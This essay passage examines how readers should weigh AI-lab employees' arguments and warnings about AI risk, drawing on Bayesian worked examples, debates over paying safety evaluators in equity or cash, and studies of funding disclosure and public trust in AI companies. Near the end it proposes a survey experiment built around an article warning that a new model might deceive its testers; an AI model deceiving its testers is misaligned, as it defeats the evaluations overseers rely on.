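Yudkowsky says the equation is only approximately true, so Barry's authority still counts as a little evidence, for three reasons. Arthur has to understand the technical arguments, or he is only reacting to how impressive they sound. Experts develop a sense of which steps are safe that they can't fully put into words. They are also more likely to know about evidence on the other side.

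The same logic applies to distrust. If working for a lab affects an essay only by leading its author to accept bad arguments, a reader who has checked the arguments has already dealt with the problem. Trusting the essay less because of the author's salary would penalise the author for a fault the reader looked for and didn't find.

Logicians call an attack on the arguer an *ad hominem*, and textbooks traditionally list it as a fallacy. In *Ad Hominem Arguments* (1998), the philosopher Douglas Walton thought this too sweeping. He distinguished two attacks that people often lump together as "circumstantial". In the first, a critic points out that the speaker doesn't practice what they preach, as when a child tells a parent who smokes that the parent can't object to smoking. In the second, a critic accuses the speaker of bias, usually because the speaker has something to gain. In one of Walton's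 stock examples, a woman argues that people have exaggerated acid rain, and her opponent points out that she is the president of a coal company.

Walton held that either attack can be reasonable if the critic uses it to raise a doubt that the speaker should answer. It is a mistake to treat it as a refutation. The coal president's job is a reason to suspect that she has not weighed the evidence on both sides, and so to look harder at her case, but it does not show that acid rain is a serious problem.

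Critics accuse lab employees of both inconsistency and bias. The charge of inconsistency is that nobody who really feared AI would help to build it. Carlsmith is an obvious target, because he joined Anthropic while warning that technology like Anthropic's could destroy humanity's future. The objection bears only on whether he believes this warning, not on whether it is true. It is also fairly easy to answer. He thinks the job might be the best way for him to help the transition to advanced AI go well, and that he would feel worse about the current situation if Anthropic did not exist. Someone can reject both judgements and still see that they make his conduct consistent with his fears. The charge of bias is harder for him to answer, because explaining his reasons can't show that he hasn't overlooked others.

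### Arguments from a selective source

A reader can check only what the author has included. Yudkowsky took up this problem in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, another essay from 2007. A biased coin comes up heads either two thirds or one third of the time, with both equally likely at the start. Somebody flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. How likely is it that the coin favours heads?

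Each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and each tail halves them. If the speaker decided beforehand to report those three flips however they landed, the odds are 2 × 2 × 2, or 8 to 1, which is a probability of 89%. But if the speaker reports every head and no tails, the other seven flips must have been tails. Three doublings and seven halvings give odds of 1 to 16, or about 6%. The speaker makes the same true report in both cases, so the listener can't interpret it without knowing how the speaker chose which flips to report.

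The main limit on screening off is that the reader must have all the relevant evidence or know how the author selected it. A reader might confirm that all five considerations in a lab employee's essay are valid. But if the author would have left out any that pointed the other way, the five are weaker evidence than they seem. The company's interest is therefore still relevant after the reader has checked them, because it helps the reader guess what is missing. The propagandist in the model by Weatherall and colleagues exploited listeners who did not allow for such omissions.

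Arguments can be one-sided even when nobody is paid to make them. Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) examined how far people should rely on Yudkowsky's views about AI. One question was whether AI would have a "fast take-off", going from modest to vastly superhuman abilities in a short time. In a later clarification, Garfinkel wrote that very high confidence in a fast take-off would have been unreasonable in the early or mid-2000s, because the case for it had significant gaps. Its supporters had not yet addressed many possible arguments for a slow take-off. When others eventually published such arguments, a number of readers moved towards expecting a slow take-off.

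A reader in 2005 could have read every line of the published case and missed this, because the counterarguments were not in print. So how much readers discount an argument for possible omissions should depend partly on how much criticism it has already faced. If hostile specialists have spent a year attacking a lab employee's essay, they have probably raised the main points it left out, and the reader can read them. A new essay deserves more caution, and so does a private memo that only colleagues have seen. But when a lab employee relies on unpublished results, the missing evidence may exist only inside the lab, where outside critics can't get it.

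### Choosing between experts

Many readers can't check the technical arguments. *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use to choose reasonably between two experts who disagree: how the experts argue against each other, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials, their interests and biases, and how often they have been right before.

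A novice who can't follow an argument can still notice which expert answers every objection and which keeps changing the subject, though this may show only who debates better. Counting the experts on each side can also mislead, because an expert who would agree with another whatever the facts were adds no evidence. More than 1,000 lab employees backed the petition on pacing AI development, but many of them work together and read the same internal documents. Their support is weaker evidence than 1,000 independent judgements would be, but stronger than a single judgement, because they could have declined to sign.

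A novice can use experts' interests to choose between them only if one has a stake and the other doesn't. That is rare in AI. Most people with first-hand knowledge of the newest models work for the companies that make them. Even in universities, nearly all the AI-ethics researchers Abdalla and Abdalla studied had some past or present tie to a large technology company. Critics of the labs can have stakes too, such as donors who share their outlook or a reputation built on predicting disaster. Their stakes are usually smaller than a lab employee's shares, but a novice who checks only one side for bias will compare the two unfairly.

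Track records are more promising. Goldman pointed out that a layperson who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether a predicted eclipse happens. Similarly, if a lab employee predicts that models will be able to do a certain task within a year, anybody can check a year later. A prediction that superintelligence would kill everyone is different, because no one could use the result to decide whom to trust. A good record on the first sort of forecast is some evidence of judgement on the second, but the two may involve different skills and incentives.

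### How much a warning should change a reader's mind

Bayes' rule turns these considerations into numbers. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a new AI system is dangerous, and then an expert warns that it is. The reader has only the bare warning to go on. The rule says

odds after the warning = odds before × P(warning | dangerous) ÷ P(warning | safe).

A 30% chance that a system is dangerous is odds of 3 to 7. An independent expert warns 80% of the time if the system is dangerous and 20% of the time if it is safe, so a warning is four times as likely if the system is dangerous. A warning therefore raises the odds to 12 to 7, or a 63% chance.

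A second speaker profits from warnings, perhaps because they make a product sound powerful. This speaker warns 90% of the time if the system is dangerous and 60% of the time if it is safe. A warning is therefore only 1.5 times as likely if the system is dangerous as if it is safe, and it raises the reader's belief that the system is dangerous to 39%. A third speaker loses by warning, perhaps because it lowers the value of the speaker's shares. This speaker warns 40% of the time if the system is dangerous and 5% of the time if it is safe. A warning from this speaker is eight times as likely if the system is dangerous, and it raises the reader's belief to 77%.

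| Speaker | Warns if the system is dangerous | Warns if it is safe | Belief after a warning | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent expert | 80% | 20% | 63% | 10% |
| Profits from warnings | 90% | 60% | 39% | 10% |
| Loses by warning | 40% | 5% | 77% | 21% |

The third speaker's warning is a statement against interest. Such statements can be very persuasive because people who lose by warning rarely do it without good reason. In the example, the effect comes entirely from the third speaker warning in only 5% of safe cases. A careless speaker who also lost money by warning, but warned in 20% of safe cases, would be only twice as likely to warn when there was danger as when there was not, and would be less convincing than the independent expert.

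When the independent expert knows about the system and says nothing, the reader's belief that it is dangerous falls from 30% to 10%. When the speaker who loses by warning says nothing, it falls only to 21%, because that speaker would keep quiet about most dangers anyway. This speaker's warnings therefore deserve more trust than an independent expert's, and their reassurances deserve less. A tie to a lab makes some of an employee's statements stronger evidence and others weaker, so "lab employees are biased" is too crude a rule.

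The calculation does not depend on whether a speaker is lying. The percentages describe how often each speaker warns, and an honest person whose judgement has drifted could have the same percentages as a liar, so a reader can adjust for a conflict of interest without accusing anyone of dishonesty.

Discounting a warning is also different from ignoring it. Even a warning from the speaker who profits from warnings raises the reader's estimate from 30% to 39%. The reader should leave the estimate unchanged only if they believe this speaker is exactly as likely to warn about a safe system as a dangerous one. That may be true of some speakers, but a financial interest alone doesn't make it true.

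Readers may not know whether a lab employee profits from warnings or loses by them. Suppose a reader thinks the two are equally likely. On average, the employee then warns in 65% of dangerous cases and 32.5% of safe ones. A warning is therefore twice as likely if there is danger, and hearing one raises the reader's belief in danger to 46%. That is closer to the 39% for a speaker who profits from warnings than to the 77% for one who loses by them, because speakers who profit give most of the warnings. The reader should also become more suspicious of the speaker, since the chance that the employee profits from warnings rises from 50% to 82%.

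A sensible reader can take a warning as evidence of danger and also as evidence that the speaker stands to gain from giving it. Two such readers can agree on every technical point and still disagree sharply about the same warning, if one thinks that talk of danger sells AI and the other thinks it frightens off customers and invites regulation. The arithmetic shows only how much readers should adjust, given what they think the speaker gains, but experiments can measure how much they actually do.

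### Whether safety staff should refuse equity

In *Pay risk evaluators in cash, not equity* (2024), Adam Scholl proposed paying cash to the people at AI companies who decide whether new models are safe to build and release. Scholl complained that nearly everyone at these companies, including those people, receives much of their pay as shares. The shares would probably lose value if the company stopped releasing models, so almost everyone whose job is to raise the alarm would lose a great deal of money by doing so.

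These employees resemble the speaker who loses by warning, which suggests an objection to Scholl's plan. If their warnings are unusually convincing because warning costs them money, taking away their shares would make the warnings less convincing. One commenter on the post called a version of this the best counterargument, saying that evaluators with shares could send a costly signal, and that colleagues would see them as ordinary members of the company and be readier to accept a painful decision. Another replied that a company's response to a risk estimate should not depend on how loyal the evaluator seems or how much money the evaluator has lost, and that if it does, the company's risk management is broken. The first commenter agreed but did not expect companies to fix this, and still favoured cash.

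The worked example supports that conclusion. The speaker who loses by warning stays silent in 60% of dangerous cases, compared with 20% for the independent expert. That speaker's warnings are more persuasive, but this doesn't help in the cases where they stay silent. Evaluators also usually report that a model is safe enough to release, and holding equity makes that reassurance weaker evidence. The case for equity is better if evaluators already report every danger they see and executives ignore the reports. Neither commenter had evidence about whether silence by evaluators or inaction by executives is more common inside labs.

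Another objection was cost. One commenter estimated that mid-level engineers and researchers at large labs earn $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two thirds of it in equity, so paying 1,000 of them entirely in cash would take roughly another $600 million a year. But Scholl's proposal covered only people who evaluate risk, a much smaller group. A company would have to say exactly who they were, which the commenters thought it should do anyway. Someone also suggested "windfall equity", which would pay out only if AI turned out to be safe and hugely beneficial. That would give staff a stake in the right outcome, but somebody would have to decide when that had happened.

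The argument resumed in 2025 in the comments on Carlsmith's post. Scholl asked Carlsmith why he was comfortable accepting equity when his job might lead him to conclude that further training or deployment was unsafe. The first Anthropic employee to answer was Drake Thomas, who also held equity. As of October 2024, Thomas worked not on safety but on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text.

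Thomas, who had argued inside the company for things that would cost it money, did not think equity had much effect on decisions like these and could not recall thinking about the shares while making those arguments. Thomas added that someone motivated by the value of the shares would put much more effort into reducing taxes on them. Another commenter objected that people are not aware of everything that influences them, so not noticing a bias is poor evidence of not having one. Thomas accepted that this was a real risk and told readers, "You're well within your rights to not believe me".

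The objection is a good one, but it would apply equally to anyone who reported any motive. It shows that introspection won't settle whether the equity sways Thomas, but not that it does. Behaviour is better evidence. A lab could record its evaluators' risk estimates and compare those of people with large and small holdings, allowing for how long they had worked there. A later comment in the thread explained why bias could easily go unnoticed. The risks of AI are so hard to measure that no single decision will obviously put humanity's survival at stake, and even honourable people tend to rationalise when the facts are that unclear.

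Thomas thought that friends and colleagues distort people's views far more than equity does, and estimated that the choice to live in Berkeley or San Francisco easily has ten times as much influence. Thomas admitted to being biased "in a ton of ways", and listed a secure, high-status job, reluctance to hurt people's feelings and the pleasure of being in the know. The tenfold figure is a guess, but the general claim is plausible, because an employee without shares would still spend time with colleagues who held them.

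As another commenter pointed out, if colleagues are the bigger problem, employees still have reason to refuse equity, and they also need a plan for dealing with their colleagues' influence. The financial influence is at least easy to remove, because an employee can quickly decline shares but can't work at a company without being exposed to its views.

Sometimes giving up a financial stake would do little to remove a conflict of interest. In an earlier exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, Scholl had put a similar question to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who is married to Anthropic's president. Scholl guessed that Karnofsky might be among the ten people who would personally lose the most money if AI development paused. Karnofsky replied that his wife did not plan to sell all of her shares. The decision was hers, the shares carried important voting rights, and selling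 them would not change his conflict of interest, real or perceived, very much, because he would still be married to Anthropic's president.

An employee who pledges shares to charities, and cares about those charities, still has a strong reason to want the company to prosper. Thomas had made a legally binding pledge to give half to charity, and described a scheme in which Anthropic matched early employees' donations three to one on up to half of their equity, and later employees' donations one to one on up to a quarter. Suppose an early employee has $10 million in shares and pledges half, and the company matches the gift in shares. The employee keeps $5 million and the charities receive $20 million. If the share price then halves, the employee loses $2.5 million and the charities lose $10 million.

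Thomas took this further and argued that, because colleagues planned to give to similar causes and together held far more shares than any one person, Thomas already had about 99% as much altruistic reason to want Anthropic to succeed as someone who also had shares to give away. If that is right, refusing equity would barely reduce this motive in employees who share their colleagues' charitable goals. The same argument applies to people who have never worked for Anthropic but hope its employees' donations will fund their field.

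Equity also affects how other people hear a warning, and one commenter thought the effect differed between colleagues and the public. An employee with shares can tell colleagues that a pause would hurt them all equally and is still the right thing to do. Outsiders find it hard to tell what is in the company's interest, and many think labs talk about extinction because it is good for business. The commenter had once expected warnings against the speaker's financial interest to persuade the public too, but changed their mind after seeing how common this view was.

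In terms of the worked example, belief in the danger rises to 77% among colleagues, who think the speaker loses by warning, and to 39% among outsiders, who think the speaker profits. If the speaker refused equity, both groups would see them as closer to the independent expert, making the warning less striking to colleagues and more credible to the public. A sceptical outsider might still point to the salary. Resigning, as Jacob Coxon did, removes the salary too, but the speaker then loses access to the company's information and meetings. The commenter based the claim about the two audiences on personal observation, and nobody in the thread offered a test of it.

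This is why some commenters held Carlsmith to a higher standard than Thomas. One thought Carlsmith was more likely to end up in a position where the public would need to see that he had as few conflicts of interest as possible. Thomas agreed that Carlsmith perhaps should have refused equity for that reason, but doubted that refusing it would improve his thinking much.

Carlsmith worried more about real bias than about appearances. He told Scholl that equity could distort a safety evaluation, and that it could also motivate employees who saw the risks clearly to do what was best for shareholders instead of the world. Explaining one's reasoning openly might expose the distortion, but it doesn't address the motive. He also thought owning shares in one's employer was worse than investing in AI generally, because someone with influence over the company's safety decisions can directly affect the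 value of those shares.

Carlsmith weighed this against the good he could do by donating the money, his own security, his freedom to fund his own projects and his family's needs. He planned to revisit his decision to accept the equity as he learned more about the role. He was less sure what the general rule should be. Labs could pay everyone in cash, or only their safety staff, while keeping total pay the same. If they did neither, safety staff could face pressure to give up their equity without compensation. Equity is a large part of total pay, so this would be a steep pay cut, and he worried that it would push capable researchers who care about money towards making models more powerful instead.

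## How readers react to industry ties in experiments and surveys

Experiments on discounting usually give people the same text under different names or funders and compare their reactions. Many of the subjects have been doctors, who learn about new drugs largely from trials that the drugs' makers paid for.

### Doctors and drug companies

For *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues invented three drugs and wrote short summaries of made-up trials of them. The trials were of high, medium or low rigour. Each summary listed the funder as a large drug company or the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), or listed no funder. The team sent the summaries to about 500 internal medicine specialists, and 269 replied. Each doctor rated three summaries that differed in both rigour and funding, according to The Incidental Economist's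 *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures*.

The doctors could tell good trials from bad ones, but they also marked a trial down if a company had paid for it. MDedge's *Just Say No to Industry-Sponsored Studies?* reported that the odds of doctors saying they would prescribe a drug were 32% lower after a company-funded trial than after one with no stated funder, and half as high as after an NIH-funded trial. If half the doctors would prescribe a drug after reading a trial with no stated funder, about 40% would prescribe it after reading the same trial with a company listed as the funder.

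Doctors discounted good and bad company-funded trials by about the same proportion, but rigour counted for more than funding. The odds that a doctor would prescribe the drug were about three times as high after a rigorous trial as after a middling one. The odds were still about twice as high after a rigorous company-funded trial as after a middling trial with no stated funder.

Discounting the rigorous trials can also be reasonable. The Incidental Economist points out that companies may withhold data, leave unfavourable trials unpublished or use ghostwriters, and that readers can't detect this from a summary, however well the trial was run. If these problems are more common in company-funded research, good trials deserve some discount too, though how much is unclear. The Cochrane review's findings support this view.

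Discounting industry-funded research can also do harm. Kesselheim's team described a large, well-designed trial of a new use for a common class of drugs. Many readers of the journal that published it thought the trial did not justify changing how they treated patients, and gave its industry funding as a key reason. If the trial was right, their patients missed out on a useful treatment.

Two other experiments found no clear discount. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues, 2014) used 75 real company-funded trials, all with favourable conclusions. The researchers disguised the drugs and gave each of 354 French general practitioners one abstract. Some versions gave no funder, some named the company, and some also listed the trial researchers' ties to it. On a scale from 0 to 10, doctors who saw both the funder and the ties were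 0.4 points less confident in the conclusions than doctors who saw neither. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.3 points less to 0.4 points more. The team designed the study to detect only a large effect, so it could easily have missed a modest discount.

Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, asked 395 Dutch psychiatrists to rate the credibility of a trial of an imaginary antipsychotic, described in an abstract. Half of the abstracts included a disclosure that a drug company had funded the trial and that one of the researchers was a consultant for the company. The average rating was 4.64 out of 10 with the disclosure and 4.76 without it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

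The psychiatrists were much more suspicious of favourable results, rating the trial's credibility at 4.29 if the new drug beat the standard treatment and 5.10 if it did not. The favourable version also reported very few side effects, so it may have looked too good to be true. When asked directly about industry funding, the psychiatrists gave an average of 8.0 out of 10 to the statement that a drug company can influence a study's results. But those with the most critical attitudes were no more likely than others to rate the company-funded abstract lower.

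The doctors in Kesselheim's study may have reacted more strongly because each read three summaries with different funders, which drew attention to the funding. The French and Dutch doctors each read only one. If so, readers may hardly think about a lab employee's salary until a critic brings it up.

### Peer reviewers who knew about conflicts

People who know they are in a study may also give the answer they think is expected of them, and doctors know they are supposed to distrust industry money. In *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review*, John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019) avoided much of this problem by running their experiment at a working journal, the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. Between 2014 and 2018, 838 reviewers assessed 1,480 real manuscripts. The journal normally hid the authors' names and conflicts of interest from reviewers. During the trial,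 roughly half of each manuscript's reviewers received the authors' full conflict declarations, or a note that there were none.

The declarations made no difference. Reviewers rated how desirable each manuscript was to publish, from 1 to 5. The average was 2.74 among those who saw the declarations and 2.70 among those who did not. When the authors had declared a conflict, the average was 2.96 among reviewers who were told about it and 2.85 among those who were not. In earlier research, the journal's editors had typically said that a difference of 0.4 points was the smallest that would change their decision on a manuscript, and the study was large enough to detect a difference of that size.

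Some of these conflicts were mild, such as government or charitable grants. Of the 525 manuscripts with a declared conflict, only 115 had one involving a company. Reviewers who saw the declarations for those 115 gave an average score of 2.88, and those who did not gave 2.85. With so few manuscripts, John and colleagues could not rule out that disclosure lowered scores by about a quarter of a point.

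In a follow-up survey, most reviewers who had received the declarations remembered them. Reviewers said that conflicts of interest were important and that they could correct for the bias if they knew about a conflict. But when asked what score they would have given in the other group, they gave almost exactly the same score as before. Of those asked whether the declarations had affected their written comments, 81% said "not at all".

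One explanation is that the reviewers had read the whole manuscript, so they learned little more from knowing who paid for it. This is the screening off that Yudkowsky described. The doctors in Kesselheim's study had only a short summary, so they had more reason to use the funder as a clue. Even a full manuscript can't reveal unpublished trials, though. John and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that the journal gave reviewers no guidance on whether to respond to a conflict by rejecting the paper, checking its methods more closely or consulting another expert.

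Like the Dutch psychiatrists, these reviewers believed that conflicts mattered but did not act on that belief when judging a particular piece of work. A survey that finds widespread distrust of AI companies is therefore weak evidence that readers will reject a particular argument by an AI company employee.

### When a company's name helps

Reviewers sometimes judge a paper more favourably because an author works for a well-known employer. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, ran an experiment at a computer-science conference on web search and data mining. Most of the 500 papers had four reviewers, two who could see the authors' names and employers and two who could not. They estimated each paper's quality from the scores of the reviewers who could not see the names, then checked whether the other reviewers favoured certain kinds of authors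 among papers of the same estimated quality.

The odds of a favourable review were 2.10 times as high if an author worked at Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook. If an ordinary paper had a 30% chance of a favourable review, an equally good paper from one of these companies would have a 47% chance. Having an author from a top university multiplied the odds by 1.58, and having a famous author multiplied them by 1.63. The estimate for companies is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.3 to 3.4, because only 90 papers had an author at one of the four.

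Some of this preference may have been justified. Two reviewers who could not see the names often disagreed about the same paper (the correlation was only 0.38), so their scores were a rough guide to quality, and the companies' papers may have been better in ways that those scores missed. Reviewers also chose which papers they wanted to review, and those who could see the names were more likely to choose papers from top companies, so the two groups may have differed in their interests as well as in what they knew.

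Later evidence suggests that authors' names still influence reviewers, though it concerns seniority rather than company affiliation. In *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, a field experiment with 530 conference submissions, reviewers who could see the names favoured submissions with more senior co-authors. Only 40% of the top-rated submissions were the same under blinded and unblinded review, partly because reviewers' judgements vary a lot regardless of blinding.

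A reviewer of a paper on web search may see an author's job at Google as a sign of skill, whereas a doctor may see a drug company's funding of a study as a reason to question the researchers' motives. A job at an AI lab suggests both skill and a motive, so an employee's argument about AI risk may carry more weight with readers who mainly wonder whether the author understands the technology and less with those who mainly wonder what the author wants.

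Tomkins and Heavlin both worked at Google, one of the companies that benefited when authors' names were visible, but they and Zhang recommended hiding the names in future.

### Speakers who argue against their interest

A recommendation like that may be more persuasive because it comes from Google. Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams tested the general idea in *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966). Participants read an interview with either a convicted criminal or a prosecutor, who argued that the justice system should have more power or less. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for less power, but he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for more.

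In *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change* (1978), Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken tested how expectations about a speaker affect persuasion. Participants read a politician's speech in favour of protecting the environment from an industrial polluter. Some learned that the politician had a background in business or in environmental causes. Others learned that the audience was friendly to business or to the environment. The speech was more persuasive when it went against what participants expected from the politician's background or audience.

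Eagly and colleagues distinguished two kinds of bias that a reader might suspect. "Knowledge bias" means the speaker's background has given them a one-sided view, and "reporting bias" means the speaker knows better but says what suits the audience. Participants saw politicians who told an audience what it wanted to hear as less sincere, but a one-sided background did not make a speaker seem dishonest in the same way. Lab employees face both suspicions, because readers may think that colleagues have shaped an employee's beliefs, or that the employee privately disagrees with the company and can't say so. A lab could reduce the second suspicion by letting its staff criticise it, but that would do little about the first.

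Political research has found a similar advantage for unexpected speakers. In *Rumors and Health Care Reform* (2017), Adam Berinsky tested corrections of the false rumour that President Obama's health-care law would create "death panels" to decide which patients deserved treatment. The most effective correction came from a Republican politician, whose party opposed the law.

In all three studies, the audience could easily work out what the speaker stood to gain, because they knew what a criminal wants from the courts and what Republicans thought of Obama's law. People disagree about whether an AI company gains or loses when its staff warn of disaster. The experiments therefore suggest that people who think these warnings hurt the labs will find them especially convincing, but they don't predict that the public as a whole will.

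### How disclosure affects the speaker

Disclosing a conflict of interest can change the advice people give as well as how others react to that advice. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked students to estimate the value of the coins in a jar. The students saw the jar only briefly and from a distance, but each received a suggestion from an adviser who had examined it closely. Some advisers earned more if the student's estimate was accurate. Others earned more if it was too high, and some of these had to disclose that incentive.

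Advisers who were paid for high estimates suggested about $20 on average when they did not have to disclose how they were paid and about $24 when they did. Students who were told how the adviser was paid discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. They estimated about $18, compared with about $17 among students who were not told, and were further from the truth.

Cain and colleagues proposed two reasons why advisers exaggerated more. Advisers who expect listeners to discount their suggestions may exaggerate to compensate. They may also feel that listeners who were warned have only themselves to blame. A follow-up by the same researchers, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), again found that disclosure could make advice more biased, but also that people discounted biased advice more adequately when they saw it alongside unbiased advice. This fits the stronger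 reaction of the doctors in Kesselheim's study, who could compare summaries with different funders.

Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters found no harm or benefit from disclosure in their own advice game, reported in *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts nor Helps* (2013). So the harm that Cain's team found is not universal and probably depends on the setting. An important difference between public argument and the coin experiment is that lab researchers who exaggerate under their own names may have to answer for it for years, while the anonymous student advisers had no reputation to protect.

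Disclosure can also put pressure on the listener. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted advice less after the adviser admitted a conflict of interest, but felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing would have signalled that they thought the adviser was corrupt. The pressure eased when a third party made the disclosure or the listener could decide in private. Someone reading a lab employee's essay at home feels little of this pressure. An official in a private briefing might feel more because the company's representative is in the room, though Sah's team did not test officials.

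### Trust in AI scientists and companies

Studies of AI have mostly asked people whom they trust. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, surveyed a nationally representative panel of American adults between 2023 and 2025. They asked the panel how credible, prudent and unbiased AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general seemed, and whether each group corrected its mistakes and did beneficial work.

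AI scientists had the worst overall ratings of the three groups. The gap came mainly from one aspect of prudence, the belief that AI research is causing unintended consequences. Americans therefore seem to worry more that AI scientists are reckless than that they say what their employers want. If the second worry were stronger, the gap should have been clearest in the ratings for bias. However, the survey grouped all AI scientists together, so it can't show whether people trust those at companies less than those at universities.

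Americans' views of AI scientists also depended much less on politics and media habits than their views of climate scientists did. They are therefore less likely to accept or reject a warning about AI simply because of the party they support, at least while AI remains a less partisan issue than climate change.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a representative 2023 survey of Americans to examine trust in government and trust in AI companies separately. The survey also asked about slowing AI development and banning some advanced systems. People who trusted the government more were more likely to favour regulation. People who thought AI was riskier were more likely to favour restrictions, while those who trusted AI companies more were less likely to. The survey recorded these attitudes at one point in time, so it can't show which of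 them caused the others.

The results suggest that people can distrust AI companies and still take the danger seriously. One reader who distrusts a lab may dismiss its warnings as self-serving, while another may think that such a company should not be building powerful AI. Both are discounting the lab in a sense, but the second ends up agreeing with much of what its most worried employees say.

In some experiments on messages about AI, the speaker's identity has mattered little. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans either a short text about AI's effect on the environment or no text. The text described either the energy that AI could save or the energy it uses, and its source was either a scientist or a journalist. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100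 (positive).

| Message | From a scientist | From a journalist |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps the environment | +20.4 points | +20.7 points |
| AI harms the environment | −28.4 points | −30.4 points |

The figures show how far each text moved opinion from 8.5, the average among participants who were given no text. The content of the text had a large effect, while the speaker's identity made almost no difference. The speaker's identity affected only one of the many other outcomes the researchers measured, a preference for refrigerators with AI features.

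The experiment provides little evidence about how readers react to lab employees, because neither speaker had an obvious stake in the conclusion. Both versions also relied on scientists, since the journalist was reporting what scientists had found. Readers might have reacted differently to a text from a company that sells AI, particularly if it described AI's benefits.

Horne (2024), in *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, did include a company with a stake, the social media platform. He showed 2,049 American users of Facebook and Twitter a mixture of true and false posts. For some participants, the false posts carried warning labels from the platform, other users, fact-checkers or an AI tool. All four kinds of label reduced trust in the false posts. Labels from the AI tool reduced it most and those from the platform least.

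Participants generally distrusted social media companies, with a median trust of −2 on a scale from −6 to 6. The companies' labels had some effect anyway, so people can distrust a company and still heed its warnings. The comparison with AI labs is loose, though, because readers give up almost nothing by doubting one labeled post, while heeding a warning about AI may mean supporting laws that would slow down a whole industry.

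The subject of a warning may matter more than its source. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about different AI risks on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise people, and messages about human extinction did worst in every demographic group. The researchers work for organisations that want to build public support for AI regulation, so they have a stake in finding messages that work. If they are right, a lab employee whose warning about extinction gets little response may wrongly blame their employer's reputation rather than the subject.

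### Polls since September 2026

Recent polls show that Americans are worried about AI. In September, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, and that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. In October, Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported an AP-NORC poll in which 8 in 10 people also wanted AI kept under human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

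It is harder to say how much of this worry comes from the companies' warnings. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, wrote that a Politico poll showed most Americans accepting AI leaders' claims that the technology could destroy humanity. But people may have got this belief from films, academics or their own use of the products instead. They may even think the leaders are exaggerating for profit but happen to be right.

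Trust in AI companies seems to be falling while worry about AI grows. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, and that fewer people trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. These trends don't rule out that people discount the companies' warnings because they distrust the companies. Such discounting should have reduced worry if the warnings were its main source, but many other events also made people afraid of AI over the same period.

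In another poll, CBS News asked why AI companies encourage people to use AI, and the answers ranged from making everyday tasks easier to replacing human workers. Asking why the same companies warn people about AI would be more relevant to whether people discount those warnings.

### Testing the employer's effect directly

None of these experiments varied the employer of a person warning about AI, which a direct test would require. Researchers could write an article warning that a new model might deceive its testers, and vary whether the byline names a researcher at Anthropic, a professor with no ties to the industry, or a researcher who had left a lab and given up all their shares. Other participants would read an article with the same bylines saying that the model was safe.

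Each article would also need two versions, one in which the author only reports the conclusion and asks for the reader's trust, and one in which the author lays out the reasoning step by step. If open reasoning works as Carlsmith and his former colleagues hoped, the author's employer should matter less in the second version. Participants should rate the danger, the quality of the argument and the author's honesty separately, and say what they think the author gains from the article.

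Including the reassuring article would help researchers work out why readers react as they do:

| What readers assume about the lab employee | Warning, compared with the professor's | Reassurance, compared with the professor's |
|---|---|---|
| Gains from frightening people | Less persuasive | As persuasive or more |
| Loses by frightening people | More persuasive | Less persuasive |
| Is untrustworthy on any subject | Less persuasive | Less persuasive |
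| Knows more than outsiders | More persuasive | More persuasive |

Readers who think labs profit from fear and readers who distrust labs altogether would both discount a warning, so an experiment that tested only a warning could not tell the two groups apart. Researchers should also repeat the experiment with AI researchers and government officials, because people who know the industry may assume different motives than the public does.

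The experiment would have to be large. If a lab byline lowers belief in the danger by a fifth of a standard deviation, a small effect by the usual standards, researchers would need about 400 people for each byline to have an 80% chance of detecting it. To detect whether laying out the reasoning halves that effect, they would need more than 3,000 people in each of four groups, or about 12,500 in total. Showing each person several bylines would save money, but people would then compare the authors' employers, as the doctors in Kesselheim's study could compare funders, and might discount a lab byline more than they would when reading a single article.

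## The charge that AI companies' warnings are marketing

How people react to a lab's warning depends partly on what they think the lab gains from it. In September 2026, a researcher resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with everyone's lives. Of the millions of people who judged this warning, some took it as a confession and others as marketing.

### Coxon's resignation and the replies

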